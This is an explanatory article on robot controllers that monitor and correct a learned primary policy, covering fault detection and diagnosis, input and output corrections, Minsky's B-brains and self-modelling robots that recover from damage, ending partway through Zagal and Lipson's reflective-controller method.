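# Robot controllers that monitor another learned controller and correct its failures

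## How a second controller can watch and correct a first

A robot controller turns sensor readings into commands for the robot's motors. Most robots use one controller for a given task, but some have a second that monitors the first. This secondary controller receives the inputs and outputs of the primary controller, which does the task, decides whether something has gone wrong, and steps in if it has.

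In most recent robots, the primary controller is a neural network that engineers trained on examples or by trial and error. The usual argument for adding a second controller is that this training has limits. In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) argues that no amount of training data will cover everything a robot meets outside the laboratory, so engineers also need mechanisms that work alongside the trained network while the robot is operating.

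### A robot that steers towards a lamp

A controller's policy is the rule that turns an observation (everything the sensors deliver at one moment) into an action (the commands for the motors). A policy is frozen when its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed while the robot is in use. Engineers sometimes freeze a policy because retraining is slow or expensive, and sometimes have to leave it frozen because its maker gives them access only to its inputs and outputs.

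Suppose a small wheeled robot has to reach a lamp. It has a light sensor on each side, and each sensor returns a brightness between 0 and 1, so the observation is a pair, o = (L, R). The action is a pair of wheel speeds, given as fractions of full speed. The policy, written π, sets the left wheel to R and the right wheel to L. When the lamp is on the left, L is larger, so the right wheel runs faster and the robot turns left towards the lamp. A learned policy would be a network that had learned a similar rule through training, and the rule would be harder to read from its weights.

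Now suppose the robot misses the lamp. There are at least four ways this could happen.

The left sensor may read 0.3 too high. If the lamp is straight ahead and the true brightness is 0.5 on both sides, the policy receives (0.8, 0.5). It runs the right wheel faster, and the robot turns left until the lamp is well to its right. This is a sensor fault, meaning that a reading no longer reflects the world as it did in training.

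Or the robot may have an actuator fault, such as a worn right motor that delivers half the speed the policy commands. The robot then veers right even though its sensor readings and the policy's commands are correct.

The owner may have changed the task and now want the robot to stay in the dark. Every part still works as before, and the behaviour is wrong only because the goal has changed.

The last possibility is that the policy itself makes an error. If the room has two equal lamps, the rule will balance one against the other and drive the robot between them. The hardware works and the task hasn't changed, but the rule is a bad one for that observation.

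From a distance, these problems look similar, but they need different repairs. The first needs 0.3 subtracted from L, and the second needs the right wheel's command doubled. Swapping L and R before the policy receives them can handle a changed task, because it turns a lamp-seeker into a lamp-avoider. But the same swap also fixes a lamp-seeker whose sensor cables are reversed, so a successful repair is weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

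A fault also differs from a failure. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Isermann, 2004) defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property from acceptable behaviour, a state that may lead to failure. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* (Khalastchi and Kalech, 2019) gives the example of a drone with a fault that does not lead to failure. One of its ailerons, the wing flaps that control roll, is stuck, but the autopilot compensates and the drone keeps flying with more drag and higher fuel use.

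### Detecting, diagnosing, correcting

The secondary controller has to detect that something is wrong, diagnose the fault, and correct it. Control engineers split diagnosis into isolation, which locates the fault, and estimation, which measures its size (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026, *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*). If the lamp robot's left sensor reads 0.3 too high, isolation identifies the left sensor and estimation finds the 0.3 error.

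The monitor is the part of the secondary controller that raises an alarm when it detects a failure. It can miss a failure, or it can raise a false alarm when nothing has failed. Agia counts these errors over whole episodes, meaning complete attempts at a task. An alarm at any point in a failed episode counts as a correct detection, but a single alarm in a successful episode, however long, makes the whole episode a false alarm.

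Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and Sheikhi and colleagues treat reducing misses and avoiding false alarms as inherently conflicting aims. The rarer failures are, the more false alarms there are for each failure caught. Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 1,000 episodes, and its monitor catches 9 of those failures but raises false alarms in 5 per cent of the good episodes. It will produce about 50 false alarms, more than five for each failure it catches. If each alarm automatically triggers a correction, a false alarm can do damage. For example, subtracting 0.3 from a healthy light sensor's reading creates the kind of fault the monitor was meant to find.

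A correct alarm does not guarantee a recovery. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports 40 trials in which a real robot packed reels and encountered 18 failures. The monitor detected 15 of them (83 per cent) with no false triggers, and a preset recovery routine corrected 13 of those 15, or 72 per cent of all failures. *RESCUE* (2026) scores an alarm by whether an intervention at that moment can still improve the outcome, so an accurate warning is worth very little if, for example, it arrives when a cup is already falling.

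### Where a correction can enter

*STAR* (2026) finds that methods that leave the policy's weights unchanged differ mainly in where they intervene along the path from sensor to motor.

**At the input.** The secondary controller edits the observation before the policy receives it:

a = π(f(o))

Here f is the edit, for instance f(L, R) = (L − 0.3, R). The edit gives the policy observations of the kind it was trained on, so everything the policy learned remains usable. But if the diagnosis is wrong, it gives the policy false information about the world.

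**At the output.** The secondary controller lets the policy compute its action and then alters the result:

a = g(π(o))

For the worn motor, g doubles the right wheel's speed. A common form of g adds a small learned correction, called the residual action, to the policy's proposed action. *Residual Policy Learning* (2018) is an early statement of the idea. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the form now usually used with frozen policies, which multiplies the correction by a factor λ, often about 0.1, to keep it small. *Policy Decorator* (2024) explains that large corrections are risky because a robot that strays far from the path its original policy would have taken usually fails.

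With output correction, g can produce actions that the policy never would, while an edited input can only draw out actions that the policy already gives for some observation. The risk is that g overrides the policy when the policy was right. The safety margin also limits how much g can correct. If the correction runs from −1 to 1 and λ is 0.1, the most it can add to a wheel command is 0.1. The lamp robot with the worn motor needs its right wheel command raised from 0.5 to 1.0, so a residual of that size would be too small.

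The second controller can make a repair in a different place from the fault. In the lamp robot, each wheel depends on exactly one sensor, so doubling L has the same effect as doubling the right wheel's command. In a network that maps camera images to the joints of an arm, there is no such simple equivalence between changing an input and changing an output.

A different controller can **take over** from the learned policy while the alarm lasts. It might be a routine that stops the robot, or one that backs it up and then returns control to the policy. RoboMonitor recovers this way. A takeover can work without a precise diagnosis, which is a large practical advantage, but the task makes no progress in the meantime, and the policy may have to resume from a position it never encountered in training.

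In **retraining**, engineers or an automatic procedure change the policy's weights. Only retraining removes a plain error from the policy itself. It requires data and time, and it can spoil behaviour that used to work. It also comes after the failures have happened, as Agia points out about retraining on human corrections. Some newer methods shorten the delay by adjusting weights while the robot runs. *RoboAda* (2026) lists several of these methods but keeps its own policy frozen.

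*Recursive Harness Distillation across Agents for Robot Manipulation* (2026) intervenes on a vision-language-action model, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It intervenes at three sites: the instruction, the action, and the network's attention, the internal step that weights some parts of the input more heavily than others. Intervening on attention requires full access to the network.

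### Two levels, and a brain whose world is another brain

The idea of one process supervising another predates any of these robots. *B-Brains*, a short section of AI researcher Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, proposed dividing a brain into two parts. The A-brain's inputs and outputs connect to the outside world, while the B-brain's connect only to the A-brain. The B-brain might detect that the A-brain keeps repeating itself, and stop it.

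Minsky's more surprising claim is that B could be useful without knowing A's goal, much as a management consultant can spot a muddle without knowing the client's trade. A B-brain on the lamp robot could detect that the wheels had repeated the same sequence of turns five times without having any concept of a lamp. Minsky also recognized that not knowing the goal can lead B to raise false alarms. If A is adding up a long column of numbers, B may mistake the work for a loop and interrupt it. He also warned that the whole system may become unstable if A and B watch each other too closely. He saw no reason to stop at two levels, since a C-brain could watch B.

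In *Metamemory*, the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) gave the two-part picture its standard form, which they applied to human memory. They called the lower process the object level and the upper one the meta-level. In monitoring, information passes up and changes the state of the meta-level. In control, information passes down and makes the object level start, continue or stop an action. They compared monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it. Control alone brings back no information, so a system needs both to regulate anything.

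The meta-level contains a model of the object level, but not vice versa. Nelson and Narens also described arrangements that fall short of a full meta-level relation. In a "spylike" arrangement, one part receives information about the other but cannot control it, as with a monitor that only writes a log. In another, the two parts are equals, like two department chairmen sharing information, and neither is meta to the other.

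They did not assume that monitoring is accurate. In one experiment they describe, students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but then recalled only 49 per cent. The students had relied on a badly mistaken judgement to decide when to stop studying. Similarly, a robot's monitor triggers corrections based on its output, whether or not that output is right.

### A model of the body or a model of the controller

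Nelson and Narens require the upper level to contain a model of the lower one. A robot can have two quite different models that loosely fit this description.

A model of the body predicts what will happen after a command, such as how far the robot will turn left if the right wheel runs faster. A model of the controller, or surrogate, predicts which command the policy will give for a certain observation, such as a higher right-wheel speed when L rises. RoboAda's body model is a set of candidate bodies, each with a probability. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) builds a surrogate of a walking policy. *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (2026) combines the two approaches by modeling policy and robot together as one unit that receives a command and moves.

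A body model can detect the worn motor because it predicts straight travel and the robot turns instead. A surrogate can't detect this fault, because the policy still responds to its observations as it always did. The surrogate also misses the faulty light sensor, because it receives the same false reading as the policy and predicts the same bad command. However, it can calculate how much each sensor contributed to a strange command, and so trace the extra speed of the right wheel to L.

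The distinction also matters for metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as metacognitive if it uses models of itself in dealing with itself. It excludes models of the system's own body, which it places at the object level, with ordinary cognition. By that definition, a robot that models its own policy could count as metacognitive, whether or not we call this self-reflection, while one that models only its legs would not.

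### The classical method, and why it strains on learned policies

Engineers used body models to supervise machines long before robots learned their policies. The classical method, as Isermann describes it, runs a fixed mathematical model in parallel with the machine, gives both the same commands, and subtracts one output from the other. The difference is called the residual, which is unrelated to the residual action above. A residual near zero indicates that the machine is working normally, and one beyond a threshold indicates a fault.

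Give the lamp robot a gyroscope, which measures how fast it turns, and the model is one line:

turning rate = (right wheel speed − left wheel speed) / distance between the wheels

For example, a robot has wheels 0.2 metres apart, and its policy commands each wheel to move at 0.2 metres per second. The model predicts that the robot won't turn. If the right wheel is worn and moves at only 0.1 metres per second, the robot turns right at 0.5 radians per second, or about 29 degrees per second. The residual is the difference between the measured and predicted turn rates, so it is also 0.5 radians per second. A gyroscope that wrongly reads a right turn of 0.5 radians per second while the robot drives straight would give the same residual. Telling the two faults apart requires more residuals that respond to different parts of the robot.

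Isermann applies this to the motor-driven valve that regulates cabin pressure in an airliner. One residual is U − RI − kω, the motor's voltage minus its resistance times its current, minus a constant times its speed. It stays near zero when the motor is healthy. The formula does not include the position of the valve's flap, so a faulty flap sensor changes other residuals but not this one. The engineers could distinguish ten faults by combining four such residuals with running estimates of the motor's constants.

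All of this depends on having equations for how the system should behave. Engineers can write them for a motor, but those equations do not cover whether a learned policy chose the right action. When the lamp robot mistakenly drives between two lamps, its wheels do exactly what the policy commands, so every residual of the body stays at zero. To catch the error the same way, an engineer would need a formula for what the policy should have done, and people usually train a network because they have no such formula. The network itself is little help. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe learned policies as hard to interpret, unreliable outside their training conditions, and resistant to the traditional tools for proving that a program behaves correctly.

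Agia objects to dropping the model and raising an alarm whenever observations look unlike those from training, because unusual observations often do no harm and many failures build up from small errors over a whole run, with no single moment that stands out. Ziegler and colleagues give an example of each problem from their simulated four-legged robot. A shove from the side produces odd gyroscope readings, but those readings are accurate and the policy needs them to keep its balance. A constant gyroscope error of 0.3 radians per second prevented proper walking in all 16 episodes.

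## Robots that model their own bodies to recover from damage

A body model that engineers write once, like the one in Isermann's method, can reveal that a robot has lost part of a leg, but it can't help the robot work out how to walk afterward because it still describes whole legs. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University built a robot that could rebuild its own model. The robot inferred how its parts fitted together from a handful of movements, then used the model to plan a gait, a repeating pattern of leg movements. When the team removed the lower part of one leg, the robot updated the model and found a different gait.

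The robot is a flat machine with a leg on each of its four sides. Each leg has an upper and a lower part, with a motorised hinge at the hip and another at the knee, so there are eight motors. The body is 14 centimetres square and a straight leg is 22 centimetres long (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006, *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities*, a companion study of the same machine). Eight sensors measure the angles of the joints and two measure how far the body tilts. No sensor measures the legs, so the robot has to infer their lengths and positions from how the body tilts when the motors turn.

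Earlier robots recovered from damage by trial and error, but this took hundreds or thousands of physical tests. In Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured*, Bongard objected that a planetary rover that keeps trying movements may damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

### Inferring a body from how it tilts

Each candidate self-model is a small robot inside a physics simulator. The companion study represents the robot's body as a table so that a computer can search through possible bodies. The table has eight rows, one for each leg part, and each row has four numbers: which part this one attaches to, which side it attaches to, the direction in which the hinge turns, and the length, between 1 and 20 centimetres. Changing the length only makes a leg longer or shorter, while changing which part it attaches to can turn a four-legged walker into something more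 like a snake.

To score a candidate, the program puts the simulated robot into the same pose as the real one and compares their sensor readings. In the companion study the error for one pose is

e = v + (differences in foot contact) + (differences in tilt) + 10 × (difference in belly height)

Here v is the speed at which the simulated robot is still moving when time runs out, a term that penalises bodies that never come to rest. Once the real robot has held several poses, a candidate's score is its worst error on any of them:

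e = max(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

A single large error on any pose so far is therefore enough to rule out a model. The robot that learned to walk used a simpler comparison, based on the tilt of its body.

The full procedure runs in a cycle:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The program evolves 15 candidate self-models that would have tilted in the same way. It alters candidates at random and keeps the ones that fit better, which Bongard called a rough analogue of natural selection.
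3. The program simulates many possible movements on all 15 candidates, and picks the movement for which their predictions differ most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program returns to step 2 with the new reading.

The third step chooses a movement that can distinguish between the candidates. Suppose two candidates are identical except that the left leg is 20 centimetres long in one and 12 in the other. Moving the right leg would tilt both bodies by the same amount, so it would not help to choose between them. Pushing down with the left leg would tilt the first body further, so a single reading from the real robot would be evidence against one of them. Bongard and colleagues call the method the estimation-exploration algorithm because it alternates between estimating the body and exploring with new movements.

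After 16 physical movements, the program uses the most accurate model to search for a sequence of motor commands that moves the simulated body forward. The real robot then executes the sequence. The researchers set the time between movements to 20 minutes, according to Scientific American, so the 16 movements took about five hours.

The program discards the old gait and evolves a new one, which is a more drastic correction than editing an input or adding a residual action.

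### Thirteen correct bodies in thirty runs

The Cornell team tested whether it helped to choose movements on which the candidate models disagreed. They compared the full method with two baselines that used the same number of physical movements (16) and simulations (about 250,000). In the first baseline, the robot made all 16 movements at random before the program built any models. The second alternated between moving and modelling, as the full method does, but picked each movement at random. The team ran each method 30 times with the intact robot and 30 times after the damage.

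| | Random movements, then modelling | Random movement in each cycle | Movement chosen for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct body plan | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean model error, intact robot | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

The counts of correct body plans are weak evidence, because a gap as wide as 13 in 30 against 15 in 60 would appear about one time in ten even if the three methods were equally good. The errors are much stronger evidence, because their means differ by several times what the scatter between runs would explain. The two baselines performed about equally on the intact robot, so the benefit came from choosing the movements rather than from alternating movement with modelling.

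Even with the better method, 17 of the 30 runs ended with an incorrect model of the robot's body. A robot outside the laboratory could not check its model against a drawing of itself, so it would need another way to detect errors. The team proposed using the disagreement among the final candidate models. Across the 30 runs, the rank correlation between disagreement and true error was 0.425. Disagreement therefore gives some indication of error, but a robot relying on it would often accept a bad model.

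The team then took the run whose candidates agreed most, which had found the correct body plan, and used its model for everything that followed. The damage results therefore come from a robot that started its recovery with the best of many attempts, whereas a robot on Mars would start with whichever model its one attempt had produced.

The program used the chosen model to evolve 30 gaits, and the robot executed all of them. The distances it covered differed from the predictions, and the team thought this was partly due to friction and to symmetrical postures, from which a tiny difference can tip the body either way. Still, the robot clearly tended to move forward, which it did not do when it made 30 random sequences of movements. When intact, it moved somewhat like an inchworm, throwing its body forward.

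Next, the team removed the lower part of one leg, leaving 9.7 centimetres. The program resumed its cycle of modelling and movement, and its estimate of the damaged leg's length was off by 2.17 centimetres on average, more than a fifth of the remaining length. The estimate was still accurate enough to evolve a gait that kept the robot moving forward. The team showed an example of this gait, so there is less evidence for the recovery than for the model.

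### What the robot had in advance

The team described their robot as recovering its own structure "with little prior knowledge". That description is fair, but the program did start with some information. It had a physics simulator, so it did not have to learn about gravity or contact with the floor. Every candidate body had eight limb parts, the same number as the real robot. In the companion study, the program also had the exact shape of the main body and treated all the leg parts as solid cylinders.

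After the damage the task became much easier, because the program kept the arrangement of the parts fixed and changed only their sizes. It could detect that a leg was short, but it could not represent a jammed motor or a leg that had twisted round, and could at best have approximated either as a wrong length.

The companion study indicates how hard the full problem is. Bongard and colleagues locked the robot's knees and gave it nine randomly chosen poses. Only one run in ten correctly identified all twelve facts that defined the body plan (where each of the four legs attached, on which side, and how its hinge turned). Finding the leg lengths alone, with everything else known, took four poses. The program relied mostly on tilt readings for this, but its estimates for the four legs were closer to equal, as they should have been, when it also had the height of the belly above the ground.

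Incorrect self-models are also the likely source of the robot's "phantom limbs". According to *Automaton, Know Thyself*, Scientific American's report on a 2011 talk, Lipson said the four-legged robot had spontaneously developed this syndrome, with arms and legs in its self-model where it had none. Several different bodies can produce nearly the same tilts, and the search sometimes settles on the wrong one. Every candidate in the 2006 experiments had the right number of parts, so an extra limb in one place presumably meant a missing limb somewhere else. A gait evolved using such a model may depend on pushing off with a leg the robot doesn't have.

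The experiments also did not test how reliably the robot detects damage. It is designed to start remodelling its body when its sensors return unexpected patterns or an outside signal indicates a change. The results cover how well it rebuilds the model after that, but not how often it would miss real damage or rebuild an accurate model because it had slipped on a wet floor.

### The soccer robots that came first

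Wheeled robots in Berlin had already learned models of their own movement. *Learning to Drive and Simulate Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Gloye, Göktekin and colleagues, 2005) describes the Free University's team for RoboCup, an annual robot soccer competition. A camera above the field tracks the robots, and a computer beside it sends them commands by radio. This loop has a delay of about a tenth of a second, during which a robot at its top speed of 2 metres per second moves 20 centimetres. The computer therefore has to base its commands on where the robot will be when they arrive.

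The team trained neural networks and simpler statistical models to predict a robot's position and orientation up to four video frames ahead. The input is 42 numbers, seven from each of the last six frames, covering the robot's positions, its orientations and the commands it received. The team then used the learned predictor as the simulator in which they developed their playing strategy. After a change of wheels or carpet, the team could record new data instead of correcting a physics model by hand. In a separate experiment, the robots learned the settings of their motor controllers by driving and measuring the result, which takes a few minutes after a modification. The team also trained a second network to choose the commands that would produce a desired motion, and showed that it could compensate for a disconnected motor.

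The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has claimed priority for the Berlin robots over the Cornell robot, including in a letter to *Science*, *Prototype resilient, self-modeling robots* (Schmidhuber, 2007). He has a good case on the broad idea, because the Berlin robots learned to predict their own movements and adapted when the hardware changed. The Cornell team made the narrower claim that theirs was the first physical system to recover its own topology, meaning the way its parts connect. The Berlin predictor does not represent parts, and instead maps recent motion and commands to future motion. In their companion study, Bongard and colleagues distinguished their work in the same way from an even earlier wheeled robot, which could predict what a command would do but could not tell its left wheel from its right.

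Whether that difference matters depends on what the model is for. To drive straight again, a soccer robot with a dead motor only needs a model that predicts where each command will take it, not one that identifies which motor has died.

### Recovering without a diagnosis

In 2013, Sylvain Koos, Antoine Cully and Jean-Baptiste Mouret published T-Resilience, an algorithm that starts from the same idea. The robot keeps its self-model of the intact body unchanged and learns where that model is no longer reliable.

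The robot tries a gait that works well in the model and measures how it performs in reality. If the real result is much worse, the program marks that kind of gait as one the model can no longer predict. It then looks for gaits that are fast in the model and likely to behave the same way on the real robot. If a middle leg is broken, gaits that put weight on it will do worse than the model predicts, while gaits that barely use it will do about as well as before. The search gradually comes to favor gaits that spare the leg, without the program ever identifying it as broken.

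Koos and his colleagues tested T-Resilience on a hexapod, a six-legged robot, with missing legs, broken legs and failed motors. It needed 25 physical tests and about 20 minutes in total. They also tested the 2006 algorithm and two methods that learn by trial and error without a self-model. T-Resilience recovered substantially better gaits than any of the three. Because all the methods ran on the same robot, this comparison is more informative than one between papers that used different robots. However, it was run by the inventors of T-Resilience, who had to build their own version of the 2006 algorithm.

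Two years later, the same group in Paris had a much faster method. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues argue against relying on diagnosis. Self-monitoring sensors are expensive, the diagnosis may be wrong, and even a correct one is useless if nobody has prepared a plan for that fault. They point out that an injured animal finds a less painful limp without understanding the injury.

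Intelligent Trial and Error does most of its computation before the robot is damaged. The hexapod has 18 motors, and 36 numbers define a gait. That is too many to explore on a damaged robot, so the team described each gait by six numbers, the share of time that each foot spends on the ground. With five possible values for each foot, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A program then ran millions of gaits on a simulated, intact robot and kept the fastest one it found for each combination. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed. The program has to build the map only once for each robot design.

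When the robot's performance drops, it picks a promising gait from the map, tries it for a few seconds, and estimates its real speed with a depth camera. It then revises its predictions with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that spreads the result of one test to similar cases. After the first test, and leaving out measurement noise, the revision for any other gait is

new prediction = old prediction + s × (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait)

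where s is the similarity between the two gaits, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait, and the damaged robot manages only 0.06. The shortfall is 0.24. A half-similar gait (s = 0.5) with a prediction of 0.32 drops to 0.20, while an unrelated gait keeps its old prediction and becomes the better candidate. One failed test can in this way rule out a whole family of gaits that lean on the missing leg.

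The program also favours gaits whose predicted speeds are still uncertain, so that it doesn't keep testing small variations of a gait that failed. It stops when a gait's measured speed is above 90 per cent of the best speed it still predicts for any gait in the map.

Cully and colleagues tested six conditions, with 40 runs in each. The table gives median speeds in metres per second, next to those of a standard hand-designed gait.

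| Condition | After adaptation | Hand-designed gait |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| One leg without power | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it cannot adapt. A more useful comparison is with the robot's own speed before the damage. The robot kept about two thirds of that speed with one leg missing and about half with two missing.

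In the four conditions with damaged or missing legs, adaptation took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The paper's claim of recovery in under two minutes holds for most runs, but the slowest 5 per cent took more than 134 seconds. The method also worked on an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. The team tried 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, and the arm usually came within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre in less than 30 seconds.

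The map makes this possible. The same kind of statistical search found no gait that worked when the team ran it without the map, directly on the 36 numbers that define a gait.

### What a diagnosis is still good for

Both of the French methods used on the hexapod still rely on a self-model, since their predictions come from a simulation of the intact robot. Cully and colleagues suggest that a robot could discover this simulation automatically, and cite the Cornell work. The hexapod experiments show that a robot can often recover without updating the model.

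This works only if some of the old behaviours survive the damage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) notes, about a successor to Intelligent Trial and Error, that this holds mainly for complex machines such as humanoids and robots with many legs. A hexapod has more legs than it needs to walk, but the lamp robot has only two wheels, and if one motor fails completely, no number of trials will find another way to drive straight. The paper also notes that the successor's Gaussian process requires heavy computation and that the method performs poorly on unknown terrain that keeps changing.

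The hexapod's map ranks gaits by how fast they carry it forward, so after eight trials the robot can walk forward again but hasn't learned how to turn or whether it can still climb a step. A corrected body model would help with all of these tasks, and a mechanic could use it to identify which leg to replace. Skipping the diagnosis is quicker if the task stays the same and a few failed attempts do no harm, but a model that predicts falls is much more useful if a failed attempt could send the robot off a cliff.

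### Body models made of neural networks

The Cornell team considered using a neural network as the self-model in 2006 but decided against it. People can look at a simulated body and see whether it is right, which they can't do with a network's weights. Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group did use a neural network as the self-model.

In 2019 Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson trained such a model for an arm with four joints. According to the university's announcement, *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), the arm moved at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training, the network's predictions matched the real arm to within about 4 centimetres.

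The arm then had to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It succeeded every time when it could correct its estimate of its position between steps, but only 44 per cent of the time when it had to rely on the model alone. An error of 4 centimetres is large for a gripper, and the perfect score depended heavily on those corrections.

To simulate damage, the researchers replaced one part of the arm with a longer 3D-printed part that set the gripper at a different angle. The robot detected the change, collected new data by moving at random, and retrained its model. It then resumed picking up objects with what Evarts calls "little loss of performance", a less precise description than the figures for the intact arm.

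These networks no longer need a list of parts, but they diagnose damage less precisely. The 2006 model could locate damage in a particular leg. A network that predicts only where the gripper will end up can detect that something has changed, but it can't identify which part.

Later models recovered some of this by learning the shape of the whole robot. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict from the joint angles which points in space the robot occupies. They report that it can both detect and identify a broken motor or a changed body. The setup needed five carefully calibrated depth cameras.

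In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson needed only one ordinary camera for this. Their four-jointed arm moves through its range in 9-degree steps while the camera takes pictures. They used 10,000 images for training and validation and kept 2,000 for testing.

The model consists of three networks. One processes the position of a point in space, one processes the joint angles, and the third combines their outputs into two numbers for that point: its density, which indicates whether the robot occupies it, and its visibility to the camera. To predict one pixel, the program takes 64 points along the line of sight and adds up the products:

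pixel = Σ (density × visibility)

Repeating this for every pixel gives a predicted silhouette. Training adjusts the networks until the silhouettes match the camera's images, so the model learns a three-dimensional shape from flat pictures.

The paper describes this as learning without prior knowledge of how the robot moves, which is a slight overstatement. The program receives the true joint angles from sensors and the camera's position. It also has built-in equations for the rotations of the first two joints, which let it treat a turning arm in front of a fixed camera as a still arm with a camera moving around it. The silhouettes were also easy to extract because the team painted the arm black and blue and put it in front of a plain background.

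To simulate damage from too heavy a load, Hu and colleagues fitted the arm with a bent 3D-printed link. The damage showed up as a mismatch between the model's predicted silhouette and the camera's image. They then retrained the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images, and its error fell as it adjusted to the bent shape. The paper's damage results measure the predicted shape, although Popular Science's *Like babies and dancers, this robot learns from studying itself* reported that the model also adjusted the arm's movements to compensate. In separate tests, with its links straight, the arm followed a spiral and steered around an obstacle.

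A legged robot from the same laboratory did move with its damaged body. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) gave the robot, which has 12 motors, a camera pointed at the ground. Its self-model uses five recent images and a possible set of motor commands to predict how the body will move and turn. About five times a second, the robot runs 100 possible sets of commands through the model and executes the one with the best predicted result.

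A second network estimates from the images how the robot has moved, without access to the commands. A large gap between the two estimates can trigger an alarm. When the team replaced the right hind leg with one whose last section was cut in half, the gap widened and the robot veered right. The robot then moved at random for about 30 minutes and collected 7,000 steps of data. The second network's estimates served as the correct answers for retraining. Afterwards, the prediction error fell and the robot walked forward again.

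The second network is a weak point because the robot uses it both to detect the damage and to judge whether the retraining has worked. If a blow broke the leg and also knocked the camera askew, the robot could retrain its model to agree with a faulty measurement.

Thirty minutes is also much longer than the hexapod's median of 66 seconds, although the robots and tasks differ. In return, the legged robot gets a model it can use to choose commands for turning or backing up as well as walking forward. Bongard asked in 2011 whether self-models would still work on machines with more than eight or a dozen moving parts. Hu and colleagues also ran their self-model on a simulated humanoid, Atlas, which walked forward and turned, but they froze its upper body and left it six working joints.

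## A robot with two controllers, one of which models the other

In 2009 Juan Cristóbal Zagal and Hod Lipson at Cornell applied the four-legged robot's self-modelling approach to a robot's controller instead of its body. They gave one robot two controllers. The "innate" controller does the task. The "reflective" controller records the innate controller's inputs and outputs, builds a model of it from those records, and uses the model to design filters that change those inputs or outputs. It doesn't need access to the innate controller's weights or layout, and it changes neither.

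Zagal and Lipson presented the design at three conferences in 2009, starting in July with *Self-reflection in evolutionary robotics* (Zagal and Lipson, 2009). The other two talks were in September. The abstract of *Towards Self-reflecting Machines*, which was published two years later (Zagal and Lipson, 2011), reports significant adaptation with "relatively few physical trials". *Resilient behavior through controller self-diagnosis, adaptation and recovery* (Zagal and Lipson, 2009) describes how the reflective controller repairs a damaged innate one. The details of the robot, the networks and the damage below come from that paper.

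### A simulated robot that follows blue light

The robot exists only in a simulator. It has six legs, 18 motors and four light sensors, with one sensor for blue and one for red on each front leg. Blue and red lights move around the floor. At each moment the robot earns

reward = (blue left + blue right) − (red left + red right)

and its score is the total over the run.

The robot can walk without the innate controller, which only steers. Each motor swings back and forth in a fixed rhythm, and Zagal and Lipson evolved the size and timing of the swings until the robot moved forward. The innate controller takes the four light readings and outputs two numbers, one that scales the swing of the nine motors on the left and one that does the same on the right. Like the lamp robot, this robot turns by driving one side harder than the other.

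The innate controller is a recurrent neural network with 34 adjustable numbers. Its internal loops let earlier inputs affect later outputs. This memory could help because the robot can get the same four readings in different places where it needs to turn differently. An evolutionary search tested candidates in three random arrangements of lights, and after about 1,000 evaluations it had produced a network that steered the robot toward blue lights and away from red ones.

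Zagal and Lipson built this network themselves and could have edited it, but they give several reasons for working from outside. A manufacturer may have locked the controller, or it may be old code that nobody understands any more. Even a complete description of a controller leaves out delays and noise, and a fault can make the description wrong. Filters are also safe to try, because an engineer can remove them to restore the original behaviour.

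### From recordings to filters

The repair takes five steps:

1. The healthy robot runs freely while the reflective controller records the light readings and the two steering outputs.
2. An evolutionary search fits a second recurrent network, the self-model, to the recording. Each candidate receives the recorded light readings, and the search minimises the gap between its outputs and the real ones, added up over the run. Zagal and Lipson held back 30 per cent of the data and stopped the search when the error on that part began to rise.
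3. After the damage, the reflective controller makes a new recording and fits a new model to it. This search starts from the healthy self-model, so it should change only what it has to.
4. Another search looks for two filters, which are also recurrent networks. One changes the light readings before they reach the innate controller and the other changes its steering outputs.
5. The robot runs with the filters in place. If its reward has not recovered by a standard that the user sets, the process continues.

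The fourth step can be written in one line. Let m be the model of the healthy controller, d the model of the damaged one, f the input filter and g the output filter. For each recorded observation o, the search tries to achieve

g(d(f(o))) ≈ m(o)

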